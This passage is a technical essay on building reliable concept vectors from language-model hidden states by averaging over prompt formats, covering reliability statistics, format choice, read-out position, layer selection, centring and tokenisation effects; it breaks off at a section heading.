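We can estimate the gain from more formats if we know how similar their directions are. Give every direction a length of 1, and let *r* be the cosine between any two of them. Each direction is then a mixture of a common part **u** and a remainder **e** that belongs to its format:

$$\mathbf{d}_j = \sqrt{r}\,\mathbf{u} + \sqrt{1-r}\,\mathbf{e}_j$$

All these vectors have length 1, and the remainders are at right angles to **u** and to each other. In the mean of *k* directions, the common part keeps its squared length of *r*, while the squared length of the remainders falls from 1 − *r* to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The cosine between the mean and the common part is therefore

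$$\sqrt{\frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k}} = \sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}.$$

The table shows this cosine for the two values of *r* that follow from Noël's results. The first, 0.375, is the average over all pairs of directions, and the second, 0.27, is the estimate for two directions that share neither framing.

| Cosine between two directions | 1 format | 4 formats | 9 formats | 25 formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
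| 0.375 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The first few formats give most of the gain. The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing, which gives the reliability of a longer test from that of a shorter one. Noël used it with *k* = 2 to correct the correlation between trends from two halves of the scoring prompts.

The formula holds only if every format contains the common part to the same degree and the remainders are unrelated. Related formats break the second condition. Noël's 36 directions come from six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, so each framing's contribution appears in six of them, and averaging all 36 reduces it only to a sixth. With the shares of variance that Noël reports, the mean of all 36 has a cosine of about 0.83 with the common part, whereas the formula with *r* = 0.375 and *k* =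 36 gives 0.98.

Close paraphrases probably give very similar vectors, so *r* is high and, by the formula, their mean should be close to the common part. But the common part also includes anything else the paraphrases share. If half of its squared length came from something orthogonal to the concept, the mean's cosine with the concept could not exceed √0.5, or about 0.71, however many paraphrases were averaged.

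### Prompt formats as a sample

The formula treats the formats as a random sample of all those that could have expressed the concept. Psychologists who study language had to learn to treat their materials this way. An experiment might compare how quickly people recognise nouns and verbs, using ten of each. Researchers treated the participants as a sample of people, but analysed the 20 words as if no others existed. Herbert Clark's 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* argued that this was a mistake. If one of the verbs is hard to read, it slows down every participant, and testing more participants only makes the spurious difference look more certain.

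Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, use a cat food trial to illustrate the general problem. A manufacturer tests two recipes over 28 days, using only seven cats, and finds that the cats eat more of one. A simple test gives a *p*-value of 0.09, which is only weak evidence because there were so few cats. Similarly, Opiełka and colleagues' 1,050 prompts are a sample of only three formats when we want to draw conclusions about a fourth.

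*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) found in simulations that ignoring this could, in extreme cases, raise the false-positive rate of the usual tests to ten or more times the intended rate, so that a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would give them about half the time.

Barr and colleagues distinguish two ways in which participants can differ. Some people are slower than others by the same amount on every word, which corresponds to the format offset. People also differ in how much the type of word affects them, which corresponds to the interaction. In their made-up data set, the true difference between two types of word is 40 milliseconds, but one participant shows a difference of 134. An analysis that allows only for overall speed can give far too many false positives. Centring has the same limitation because it removes the offset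 but leaves the interaction. To judge whether a contrast such as sea minus desert would hold in a new format, we need to know how much it varies between the formats we already have.

The same argument applies to recordings of brain activity, which, like hidden states, are long lists of numbers that vary with the stimulus. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* warns that running one analysis by participant and another by stimulus doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate, and recommends a single model that treats both participants and stimuli as samples. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, gives the same advice to anyone whose conclusions are meant to cover all stimuli of a certain kind.

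Prompt formats fit this picture imperfectly, because nobody draws them at random or has a list of all possible formats to draw from. Noël acknowledges that the twelve framings are a designed set, so the variance they produce depends on how different the chosen framings are. Treating the format as fixed is also sometimes correct. For example, a company that monitors a single product whose system prompt never changes only needs a vector that works in that format.

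### How many formats a ranking needs

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a method for calculating how far a result would carry over to other samples of materials. It separates the object of measurement (whatever the researcher wants to tell apart) from the facets (the conditions of measurement that could have been different). *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the two stages of the calculation for essay marking. A G study estimates the variance from each source when there is one rater and one task. A D study uses those estimates to predict the reliability of a mean over several raters and tasks.

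In Noël's study, the objects of measurement are models, and the score is how well a direction separates test prompts from deployment prompts. The facets are the prompt formats and the blocks of scoring prompts. With *k* formats and *n* blocks, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model×format}}/k + \sigma^2_{\text{model×item}}/n + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}/(kn)}.$$

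Each σ² is a variance. The numerator reflects consistent differences between models, and the other terms reflect how those differences change across formats or blocks. A reliability of 1 means that a new set of formats and scoring prompts would give the same differences between the models. Researchers often aim for 0.80.

Noël divided the scoring prompts into four blocks. With one format and one block, Noël gets 0.018 for the four Qwen 2.5 models. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise this only to 0.021, because models' different reactions to formats produce 13.4 times as much variance as their different reactions to scoring prompts. Unlimited formats would raise it to 0.541, but that figure appears to assume all four blocks. With one block, the same estimates give about 0.23.

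A simpler check, ranking the four models separately for each of the 36 pairs of framings, supports the main point. The rankings show little agreement, with a Kendall's W of only 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median W was 0.740 in simulated designs of the same shape with real differences between the models.

The formula omits the format offset because a format that raises every model's score equally doesn't affect their ranking, just as an offset cancels when we subtract the vector for desert from the vector for sea. The offset does matter when judging whether a model's score is high in absolute terms. A second coefficient, which Noël puts at 0.014, therefore adds the offset to the error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines the same two coefficients for ratings that language models produce under several prompts. For concept vectors, the second coefficient corresponds to comparing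 an uncentred vector for bread with a vector from another paper that used different formats.

The number of formats needed for a reliability of 0.80 depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Formats needed |
|---|---|
| Models differ as little as Noël's Qwen 2.5 estimates suggest | No number is enough |
| Models differ as much as their published scores imply | About 9 |
| Noël's estimates for the OLMo-2 models | 10 |
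| Evaluation and deployment framings count as separate facets | 56 evaluation framings |

"No number is enough" applies to the scoring prompts that Noël had. With unlimited scoring prompts, the same estimates imply that about 185 formats would be enough. The figure of 9 is optimistic, because the four models' published scores span 0.102, while their scores averaged over all 36 pairs span 0.023. The figure of 10 doesn't have this problem, but it comes from a family whose models differ much more consistently.

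The last row shows the problem of related formats again. The reliability of the complete design is 0.629 if we treat the 36 pairs as unrelated formats, but 0.257 if we treat them as six framings crossed with six others. Noël shows that the first analysis always overestimates reliability when models react differently to the individual framings. The reliability of an average over 36 prompts therefore depends on how many of their components are really different.

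All these estimates are rough. With four models, they rest on three degrees of freedom, and when Noël repeated the single-format analysis on Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the reliability ranged from 0.053 to 0.263. The uncertainty can be very wide. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), with five models, estimates the reliability of safety scores at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, and reasonable changes to the analysis give estimates from 0 to 0.58. One safeguard is to run the whole analysis on simulated data. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) generates data in which all five of its measuring instruments reflect the same underlying preferences, which shows how much disagreement the analysis would report when there is none.

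Averaging over formats does not reduce the variance that comes from details of the scoring procedure, which researchers also overlook. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers to include and which tokens to drop. These details account for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

The number of prompt formats needed also depends on what we want to tell apart. The preprint *Measured or Real?* (2026) uses 32 prompt configurations, which vary the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples, to measure how difficult each of 2,365 science questions is for a model. For every model that does better than chance, the mean over all 32 has a reliability of at least 0.85. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a mean over 32 configurations could reach 0.85 even if a single configuration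 had a reliability of only 0.15. Thirty-two configurations are plenty for this, but they might be far too few to rank models by evaluation awareness.

For a concept vector, the objects of measurement are the concepts, so Noël's 9 or 10 formats do not carry over. The similar number in the earlier table, where nine formats gave a cosine of 0.92, answers a different question. The equivalent calculation would use the average squared lengths of the parts in the additive model:

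$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathbf{c}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathbf{c}} + \sigma^2_{\mathbf{g}}/k + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/(nk)}$$

A researcher can estimate all three terms from a crossed table of concepts and formats with several prompts in each cell. The formula treats the formats as independent, so it overstates how much averaging over a set of paraphrases helps.

### Keeping the spread as well as the mean

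A mean doesn't show how much the averaged vectors differed. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) represent a concept by a distribution of vectors instead. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts about a concept such as "bird" and 5,000 unrelated texts. They then drew 1,000 texts from each group and trained a linear classifier on the hidden states at each text's last token, using the classifier's weights as one vector for the concept. They repeated the sampling and training 1,000 times, computed the mean and variance of each coordinate, and sampled new vectors from the resulting Gaussian distribution.

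Two vectors from different draws typically had a cosine of 0.8 to 0.9. This spread comes from the choice of example texts. All the draws came from the same pool, so the spread doesn't measure the effect of prompt format, and it could be narrow even for a vector that changes completely in another format. Applying the same method to one vector per format would give a variance that reflects the interaction between concept and format. But three formats are too few to estimate a variance for thousands of coordinates, and keeping the three vectors would be simpler.

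Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their distribution helps with steering, by making Llama 2 7B write joyful film reviews when the prompt asked for angry ones. GPT-4o rated the reviews for joyfulness. At the best strength for each method, vectors from within one standard deviation of the distribution's mean scored 2.98, a single classifier trained on all the texts scored 3.02, and a difference of means scored 1.80. The vectors from the distribution produced somewhat more fluent text than the single classifier did.

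These results are hard to attribute to the distribution, because the researchers averaged the sampled vectors before adding them to the model. The average of many samples from a symmetrical distribution is close to its centre, however widely the samples scatter. Vectors sampled within one and within five standard deviations should therefore have given almost the same result. But at the strength that worked best for the one-standard-deviation vectors, the joyfulness scores were 2.98 and 1.68 respectively, so much of the variation is probably noise from generating and rating the reviews. A stronger reason to keep a distribution is that researchers can use it to report how uncertain a vector is, or to check whether a finding holds for each format's vector separately.

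### Reliable but wrong

An averaged vector is reliable if a new sample of formats would give the same vector, and valid if it represents the concept it is named after. Under the conditions above, using more formats improves reliability, but it doesn't improve validity if all the formats share the same flaw, such as an answer that always begins with a bracket.

In Noël's data, one correction made the scores more reliable but not more valid. A direction can score well even if it has nothing to do with evaluation, so Noël compared the scores with those of content-free directions, which come from the same procedure with the labels scrambled. Subtracting the content-free average from each score and dividing by the spread of the content-free scores raised the reliability from 0.123 to 0.484 across seven models, so the corrected scores distinguish the models much more consistently. But two of the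 four Qwen 2.5 models score below the content-free average. For these two, the correction reliably measures what Noël calls "a stable property of the wrong thing", namely how far they fall below that average.

Reliability still matters, because a vector that changes with every new format can't be a valid measure of anything that stays the same across formats. But *r* can be high, the spread narrow and the reliability above 0.80 even if the vector mostly represents the readiness to explain bread. Separating that readiness from the concept requires a format in which the model processes bread without being about to explain it, because no calculation on the vectors from those formats can separate the two.

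## How to choose the formats and build the average

Choosing the prompts is most of the work in building a format-averaged vector. The arithmetic is short, but some of its steps also affect the result, and these steps differ across published methods.

### Deciding what may change

The first step is to list the changes to a prompt that should leave the concept intact, because this list determines what the vector represents. For example, a researcher who varies only the wording of a question about bread gets a vector for bread as it appears in one kind of question in one language.

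Wording is worth varying across the formats in almost every case. Question type is worth varying if the vector should represent bread in general rather than bread as something to explain. Language is worth varying if the claim is about the concept rather than the English word, although translation can also change the concept, since French has no single word that matches "mind". Chat markers, which separate the user's turns from the model's, are worth varying if the vector has to work outside a chat, for example in a base model without chat training.

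The researcher also has to decide whether to include the concept's name in the prompts. If every prompt contains the word "bread", the average may partly represent the word's spelling. Template Lens avoids this by averaging over texts that lead up to the concept. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* used 200 such texts for each concept, none of which contained the concept's own words.

### Choosing the formats and filling the table

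It is better to vary what the model is about to write at the read-out position than to paraphrase one prompt, since ten paraphrases of "Tell me about bread." are nearly equivalent to a single format. For example, the model could be about to write an explanation in one format, a letter in another and an unrelated fact in a third. The formats can also differ in language, layout and where the concept appears in the prompt.

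Looking for the single best format is less useful because the best format may differ between models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* used puzzles that require a concept without naming it. For example, one puzzle asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unnamed concept is "black hole". The researchers put 1,518 such puzzles into three forms and recorded how often their method ranked the unnamed concept among the ten best readings of the model's hidden states.

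| Model | Question | Description, then instruction | Instruction, then description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.3% | 53.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.3% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

The best format for Llama is the worst for Gemma. Some of the difference may come from the method's search for candidate concepts, which also worked better with some formats than others. Qwen3's figures are very low, and the model may not have formed the concept at all in these prompts. Researchers should therefore check that a model can do the task in each format before building anything from it. They should drop a format only if the model fails the task, and not because its vectors differ from the rest, since averaging is meant to handle those differences.

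Every concept has to appear in every format. If a concept doesn't fit a template (as in "a photo of a justice"), the simplest remedy is to drop that template for all concepts. If one format ends with an unrelated fact as filler, the facts should also be the same for every concept.

A common alternative is to collect many varied texts for each concept. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, used 72 contrastive prompts per concept, drawn from texts that a language model wrote across diverse domains. They subtracted the mean hidden state of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. These texts vary more than a few hand-written templates, but each concept has its own set, so they don't form a crossed design, and differences in topic or style can end up in the vector. To guard against one form of this when comparing words for states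 of water with temperatures, Cowley and colleagues checked that the temperature texts contained no water words and the water texts no numeric temperatures.

### Where to read the hidden state

The last token of the concept is the earliest position at which the model has seen the whole name. Reading the hidden state there avoids much of the model's preparation for an answer, particularly if the question comes later. However, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "Bread: explain this word" and "Bread: translate this word" give exactly the same hidden state at "Bread". Formats read at this position therefore have to differ before the concept to count as separate formats.

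The mean over the concept's tokens has the same limitation, and it also includes positions where the model has processed only part of the name. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* uses this mean with the template "Here is a word:". For a one-token word, the mean and the last token's hidden state are the same.

Preparation for the answer is strongest at the last token of the prompt, so that token is a poor choice if every format asks for the same kind of answer. If the formats ask for different kinds of answer, much of that preparation becomes part of the interaction between concept and format, which averaging reduces.

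A fourth option is to put a fixed piece of text after the concept and read the hidden states at that text's tokens. By then the model has processed the whole concept but is processing the added text.

### The carrier prompt

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reads concepts this way, from what it calls a carrier prompt. The prompt begins "Remember the following concept in your mind." and gives the concept after the label "Concept:". It ends with an unrelated statement, "Fact: The capital of France is Paris." The vector for a concept *c* is

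$$\mathbf{v}(c) = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(\mathbf{h}_t(c) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_t\big),$$

where **h**ₜ(*c*) is the hidden state at position *t* in the sentence about Paris, **μ**ₜ is the mean at that position over 300 calibration words, and the weights αₜ add up to 1. This is centring done separately at each position.

The weights come from J-lens, a method that gives each single-token word a reference direction. Moving a hidden state along the direction for "airport" makes the model more likely to write "airport", at that position or later. For each position in the closing sentence, the researchers measured how closely the centred hidden states of the 300 words matched their reference directions, and they gave more weight to positions with closer matches.

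They tested the vectors on 500 other words, each a single token in all five models they studied, by making the model read each one in two pieces, such as "air" and "port". Of the 500 reference directions, the right word's was the most similar to the carrier vector in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Using only the first piece gave 29.0% to 58.2%, and the mean of the two pieces gave 23.4% to 66.8%.

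So the carrier prompt recovers a whole word from its pieces. The researchers did not try reading at the concept's own last token, so the test doesn't show whether reading a later sentence works better than that. A fairly rough match can also be enough to pick the right word out of 500. In a related check on the same words in three of the models, the median cosine between a carrier vector and its own word's reference vector was between 0.34 and 0.45.

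A harder test used 37 pairs of concepts with the same first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". The researchers counted a pair as correct if the hidden state from each concept's puzzle matched that concept better than the other. Carrier vectors gave between 19 and 26 correct pairs in the five models. In the three smaller models, they gave 22, 26 and 19, while the mean of the concept's token directions gave 18, 7 and 7. Some failures may come from the puzzles' hidden states rather than the carrier vectors.

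With the carrier prompt, the model is about to write the same words whatever the concept is, so it isn't preparing to explain the concept. But the instruction to remember the concept could still prepare the model to mention it later. The position weights may even favour such preparation, because they are larger where the hidden states align with directions that make the model write the concept's word. Weighting all positions equally would avoid that bias, although nobody seems to have tested this with carrier prompts. A carrier prompt is still only one format, so it belongs in the average alongside others.

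### What pooling over tokens adds

The most direct comparison of last-token and mean read-outs comes from *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, a 2026 ICML paper. The researchers gave Qwen3 14B 1,024 image captions, asked it to imagine each scene, and let it write 128 tokens. They took hidden states from the final layer and measured whether captions with similar vectors belonged to similar images, according to a separate vision model. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is higher when the two sets of similarities agree more closely.

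The mean over the generated tokens reached 0.410, higher than any individual token. The mean over the prompt tokens reached only 0.184, which was no better than the best single tokens near the end of the prompt.

These figures need some caution because, according to the paper, averaging can itself affect the alignment score, even between unrelated sets of vectors, and the two means pool different numbers of tokens. But individual generated tokens also scored higher than individual prompt tokens, so the advantage of generated text isn't only due to averaging more positions. A greater problem for concept vectors is that the model writes different text for each concept. In this study it typically began with generic remarks, repeated the prompt and gave related facts before describing the scene. A mean over such text may capture the meaning of a caption well but still mix the concept of bread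 with butter, ovens and whatever else the model mentions.

*Detecting the Disturbance* averages hidden states over all the prompt's tokens, then subtracts an average computed the same way for other words. Template text before the word gives the same hidden states whichever word follows, so the subtraction removes them, at least when the words have the same number of tokens. The result comes only from the hidden states of the word and the text after it, even though the average covers the whole prompt.

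Leaving tokens out of the mean doesn't remove their influence on it. In the preprint *Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over 𝔽₂* (Miyashita, 2026), the vector for a concept is the mean over a short context, excluding the system prompt before it. But the model processes the system prompt first, so the prompt can still change the hidden states being averaged. With a system prompt about formal hierarchies, a classifier trained on such vectors from Gemma 2 got 14 of 15 test pairs right (for example, that an eagle is a bird), compared with 9 without the prompt. This is weak evidence for the size of the effect, because there are only 15 pairs and the two results come from different layers. Miyashita also notes that longer contexts dilute the concept, which is a reason to keep the pooled text short.

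There is little evidence that, for prompts, pooling across token positions beats a well-chosen single position. I would use one position per prompt, chosen by the same rule in every format, and average only across formats.

### Choosing the layer

A model with 80 layers gives 80 candidate vectors for each concept, so the best one will look good partly by luck. The choice of layer can also determine the result of an experiment. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, researchers asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered by adding a vector. The model was right in 89.6% of trials when they added the vector at layer 0, but in only 37.7% at layer 6.

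Some studies choose the layer using the same task whose results they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses layer 37 of the 62 in Gemma 3 27B for most of its experiments because that layer, together with the chosen steering strength, gave the highest rate of detecting and naming an added concept. The resulting bias is probably small with 500 concepts, but it might not be with 20.

The carrier-prompt study chose its layer on the 300 calibration words, before using the 500 test words. In all five models the chosen layer was at least three quarters of the way through the network, which may reflect a criterion based on what the model is likely to write. Cowley and colleagues analysed a fixed set of four evenly spaced layers in a small Gemma model instead of choosing one.

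We should choose the layer using a test that matches the vector's intended use. If the vector needs to work across formats, we can build vectors for some calibration concepts from all the formats but one, and measure how often they identify the right concept in the remaining format. We repeat this at each layer, leaving out each format in turn, and take the layer with the highest average accuracy. We don't use the concepts under study or the formats held out for evaluation to make this choice.

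### Centring, scaling and averaging

The first step is to average the hidden states for each concept within each format, which gives one vector per concept per format. Pooling all of a concept's prompts at once would give a format with 50 prompts five times the weight of one with 10. The next step is to centre the vectors within each format, which removes that format's offset.

A concept vector depends on which comparison words we use to centre it. *Detecting the Disturbance* reprints Lindsey's list of comparison words, which begins "Desks, Jackets, Gondolas" and consists largely of plural nouns. If we subtract their mean from the vector for "castle", the result will probably partly represent the fact that the word is singular. Using comparison words of the same grammatical type as the concepts avoids this.

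Scaling the vectors to equal length before averaging keeps formats with longer vectors from dominating the mean. Suppose a concept's centred vectors from two formats are at right angles, one with length 3 and the other with length 1. Their mean has a cosine of 0.95 with the longer vector and 0.32 with the shorter, so it mostly represents the first format. If we scale both to length 1 first, the mean has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

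Scaling every vector separately has a drawback. If a concept barely registers in some format, its centred vector there is short and mostly noise, and scaling it up gives that noise a full vote. A compromise is to divide all the vectors in a format by one number, their root-mean-square length:

$$\mathbf{v}(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{h}(i,j) - \bar{\mathbf{h}}(j)}{s_j}, \qquad s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \mathbf{h}(i,j) - \bar{\mathbf{h}}(j)\rVert^2}$$

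Here **h**(*i*, *j*) is the mean hidden state for concept *i* in format *j*, the bar marks the mean over all *N* concepts in that format, and *s*ⱼ is the typical length of the vectors in format *j*. Each format then has the same overall influence on the average, but a vector that is shorter than others in its format stays shorter.

This differs from scaling the finished vector to length 1, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, *Detecting the Disturbance* and Cowley and colleagues do. Scaling at the end doesn't change the direction and only requires the researcher to set the strength separately when steering. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* sets it as a multiple of the median length of the model's hidden states at that layer, so a strength of 1 adds a vector about as long as a typical hidden state.

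*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* clips extreme values before comparing vectors so that a few very large coordinates don't dominate the similarities. Template Lens multiplies each centred mean by the inverse of a covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which the hidden states already vary a lot. This helps to tell concepts apart, but the result is no longer the average shift that the concept causes. That may be one reason why Template Lens did worse than the carrier prompt when researchers swapped one concept for another inside the model. The new concept's answer was among the model's ten most likely next tokens in 7% to 28% of trials with Template Lens, compared with 28% to 61% with the carrier prompt.

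The last step is to average the hidden states, giving each format equal weight. Giving more weight to formats that agree with the others would favour any group of near-duplicates, and a handful of formats is too little data to estimate weights well. If two formats are clearly related, such as two English multiple-choice layouts, we can average them with each other first and count the pair as one format.

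The vector for each format is worth publishing along with the average, so that readers can check whether the formats agreed. The release should also include the exact prompts, the read-out position, the layer and the comparison words. These details are easy to get wrong. For example, *Detecting the Disturbance* gives 50 comparison words in its main text but lists 100 in its appendix, including "Butterflies" twice.

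### Recent recipes compared

The first recipe in the table is Lindsey's, and the last is the one that Cowley and colleagues use.

| Recipe | Read-out | Mean subtracted | Held constant | Varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me about {word}." | Last token before the reply | 100 other words | Wording and request to explain | The word |
| "Here is a word: {word}" | Mean over the word's tokens | 99 other words | Text before the word | The word and its number of tokens |
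| Carrier prompt | Weighted mean over a closing sentence | 300 words, position by position | All text except the concept | The concept |
| Short context | Mean over the context, without the system prompt | None | System prompt | The concept and its context |
| Generated text | Mean over 128 generated tokens | None before the comparison | Instruction to the model | The input and everything the model writes |
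| Contrastive texts | Mean over all tokens of many texts | Texts without the concept | How the researchers produced the texts | Wording, topic and length |

The first three recipes change almost nothing except the concept, so they allow clean comparisons between concepts within one format. The contrastive texts and the model's own writing vary in format, but the format varies along with the concept, so we can't subtract its effect. None of the six recipes puts every concept into several deliberately different formats, though the first three can each supply one format for such a design.

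### A plan for 20 concepts and six formats

Suppose we want vectors for 20 everyday things, such as bread, that stay stable when the wording, question type, language, layout or chat markers change. We take the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and choose six formats that differ in what the model is about to write.

| Format | What the prompt contains | What the model is about to write | Use |
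|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Chat markers and "Tell me about {word}." | An explanation | Building |
| Fact | The word, then an unfinished fact about something else | The end of the fact | Building |
| Choice | A question about the word with two lettered answers | A letter | Building |
| French | The French word, then a label asking for the language | The name of a language | Building |
| Record | A database entry with the word, then an empty field for a page number | A number | Held out |
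| Description | A description without the word, then a question about the language it is in | The name of a language | Held out |

Each format has ten versions, which are the same for every concept. The fact format uses ten different facts. The choice format uses five questions, each with the answers in both orders, so that a preference for A or B mostly cancels out. In the description format, each concept has one description, followed by ten differently worded questions.

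The 20 concepts in six formats, with ten versions each, require 1,200 runs of the model. Another 20 concepts, used only to choose the layer, are run in the four building formats, which adds 800 runs. Each run gives the hidden states at all layers, so comparing layers needs no further runs. In a model like Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the last-token hidden states from all 2,000 runs take up about half a gigabyte at 16 bits per number.

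After choosing the layer, we build the vectors in this order:

1. Average the ten versions for each concept in each format. This turns 1,200 hidden states into 120 vectors, of which 80 are for building and 40 for testing.
2. Subtract from each vector the mean over the 20 concepts in its format.
3. Divide the vectors in each format by that format's typical length.
4. Average each concept's four building vectors. This gives 20 format-averaged vectors.

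If the interactions are unrelated, averaging reduces their squared length to a quarter and the noise's squared length to a fortieth, so a seventh format is a better use of extra effort than more versions. Twenty is also a small number of concepts to centre on, and adding comparison words to every format would help with little extra work.

Of the two held-out formats, the record changes the layout but keeps the English word, while the description omits the word. A vector that identifies bread in the record but not in the description may represent the word more than the concept. The description may also just be unclear, so it helps to check that the model can name each thing from its description.

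The choice of held-out formats is somewhat arbitrary. With 400 more runs, we can also run the calibration concepts through the last two formats. We can then hold out any two of the six formats, which gives 15 splits, and repeat the choice of layer and the averaging for each split. If the vectors do well in most splits but badly whenever the French format is held out, for example, the average depends on including a second language.

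Once the tests are done, it makes sense to build the final vectors from all six formats. If the vectors differ between formats about as much as Noël's directions did, then by the earlier formula, averaging six formats instead of four raises the mean's cosine with the part they share from 0.77–0.84 to 0.83–0.88. Using all six leaves no format for testing the final vectors, so the results to report are those from the 15 splits.

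## How tokenisation and layout leak into the average

Swapping one concept word for another in the same format can change the number of tokens in the prompt, their positions and which token's hidden state a researcher reads. Averaging treats the two prompts as identical apart from the concept, so when such a difference recurs in every format, the average keeps it as part of the concept's representation.

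### One word, several sets of tokens

Tokenisers usually keep frequent words whole and split rare ones. Many also treat a word with a space before it as a different item from the same word without one. For example, GPT-2's tokeniser has a single token for "farther" after a space but otherwise splits the word into three pieces. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) shows that capitalisation also affects tokenisation in Llama 2 7B.

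| Tokeniser | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | "farther" after a space | farther |
| GPT-2 | "farther" with no space before it | f + art + her |
| GPT-2 | "Farther", with or without a space | F + art + her |
| Llama 2 7B | "Hawaii" | Hawai + i |
| Llama 2 7B | "hawaii" | ha + w + ai + i |
| Llama 2 7B | "northeastern" | n + ort + he + astern |

Small changes of format can change how a word is tokenised. Quotation marks around a word remove the space before it, and a heading or the start of a sentence adds a capital. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses templates including "Yesterday I {X}, so I" and "past_tense({X}) =". The verb follows a space in the first and a bracket in the second, so some verbs may be a single token in one and several tokens in the other. The study's answer words were chosen so that the first token identifies the answer under the Llama, Gemma and Mistral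 tokenisers, and the words inserted into the templates need a similar check.

The number of tokens can vary even when the surrounding text is fixed. To build vectors for temperatures, Cowley and colleagues used sentences such as "The thermometer reads about 55°C" and changed only the number. But Gemma 2's tokeniser splits numbers into digits, so 5, 55 and 100 take one, two and three tokens. Above zero, hotter temperatures therefore tend to have more tokens.

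### How a model reassembles a split word

Splitting would matter little if the model always rebuilt the word from its pieces. Feucht and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recover a token and its neighbours from a hidden state in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a split word or a name, the classifiers became much worse within the early layers at recovering that token and the ones before it. Their accuracy did not drop this way at other tokens. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word.

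Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the whole word could be found in the hidden state at its last piece. They split single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state at the last piece with the input embeddings of the full vocabulary. At layer 15 of Llama 2 7B, the original word's embedding was the closest in more than 80% of cases, and for 93.2% of the words it was the closest in at least one layer.

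Words without a token of their own have no embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state from the word's last token and put it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. The model produced the right word in 64% of cases with hidden states from layers 5 to 7, but for 22.6% of the words no layer worked. A failure doesn't prove that the model lacks a representation of the word, because the model may be unable to use a hidden state in an unusual place. Still, if a list of concepts includes many rare names, the last token's hidden state may not represent some of them well.

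The result also depends on where the split falls. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split 8,933 single-token words in two and measured the cosine between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state of the whole word, near the end of Llama 2 7B. The cosine was 0.94 for "fo" + "lder" but only 0.51 for "fo" + "od", and 0.91 for "po" + "or" but 0.48 for "err" + "or". The model predicted much the same continuations after "ad" + "vanced" as after the whole word, such as "technology". But it predicted "raft" and "iet" after "advance" + "d", apparently because it processed the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

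These failures affect what the model predicts next. Among the fifth of words with the highest cosines, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% among the fifth with the lowest cosines.

Busigin and Pinter studied how reassembly works by pairing successes with failures that share a piece, then patching parts of the successful run into the failed one. "Poor" and "error" share their last piece. Patching the attention output at that piece in layer 1, the second layer, closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. "Folder" and "food" share their first piece. For them, the same patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output closed 53%. Attention thus carries information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines the two.

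Words split into more tokens take more layers to assemble. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden state contained enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. Across 12 models, two-token words needed one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, now the usual kind, and five to ten in models with learned absolute positions. A concept vector taken at layer 3 may therefore come from comparing a fully assembled word with a partly assembled one. Using later layers avoids this problem but doesn't prevent the failures. For example, the cosine of 0.51 for "food" comes from layer 30 of 32.

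Busigin and Pinter also found a direction at layer 2 that separates well-assembled words from badly assembled ones. They computed it as the difference between the two groups' means, and it separates them with an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. The comparison leaves out the middle 60% of words, which inflates both figures. Researchers often build concept vectors the same way, so if one group of concepts has more badly assembled names than another, the vector between the groups will point partly in this direction.

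Every word in that study has its own token, because the researchers needed that token as a reference. The training data must have contained "n" + "ort" + "he" + "astern" many times and "fo" + "od" hardly ever, so the model may handle ordinary split words better than these artificially split ones.

### Why more formats may not help

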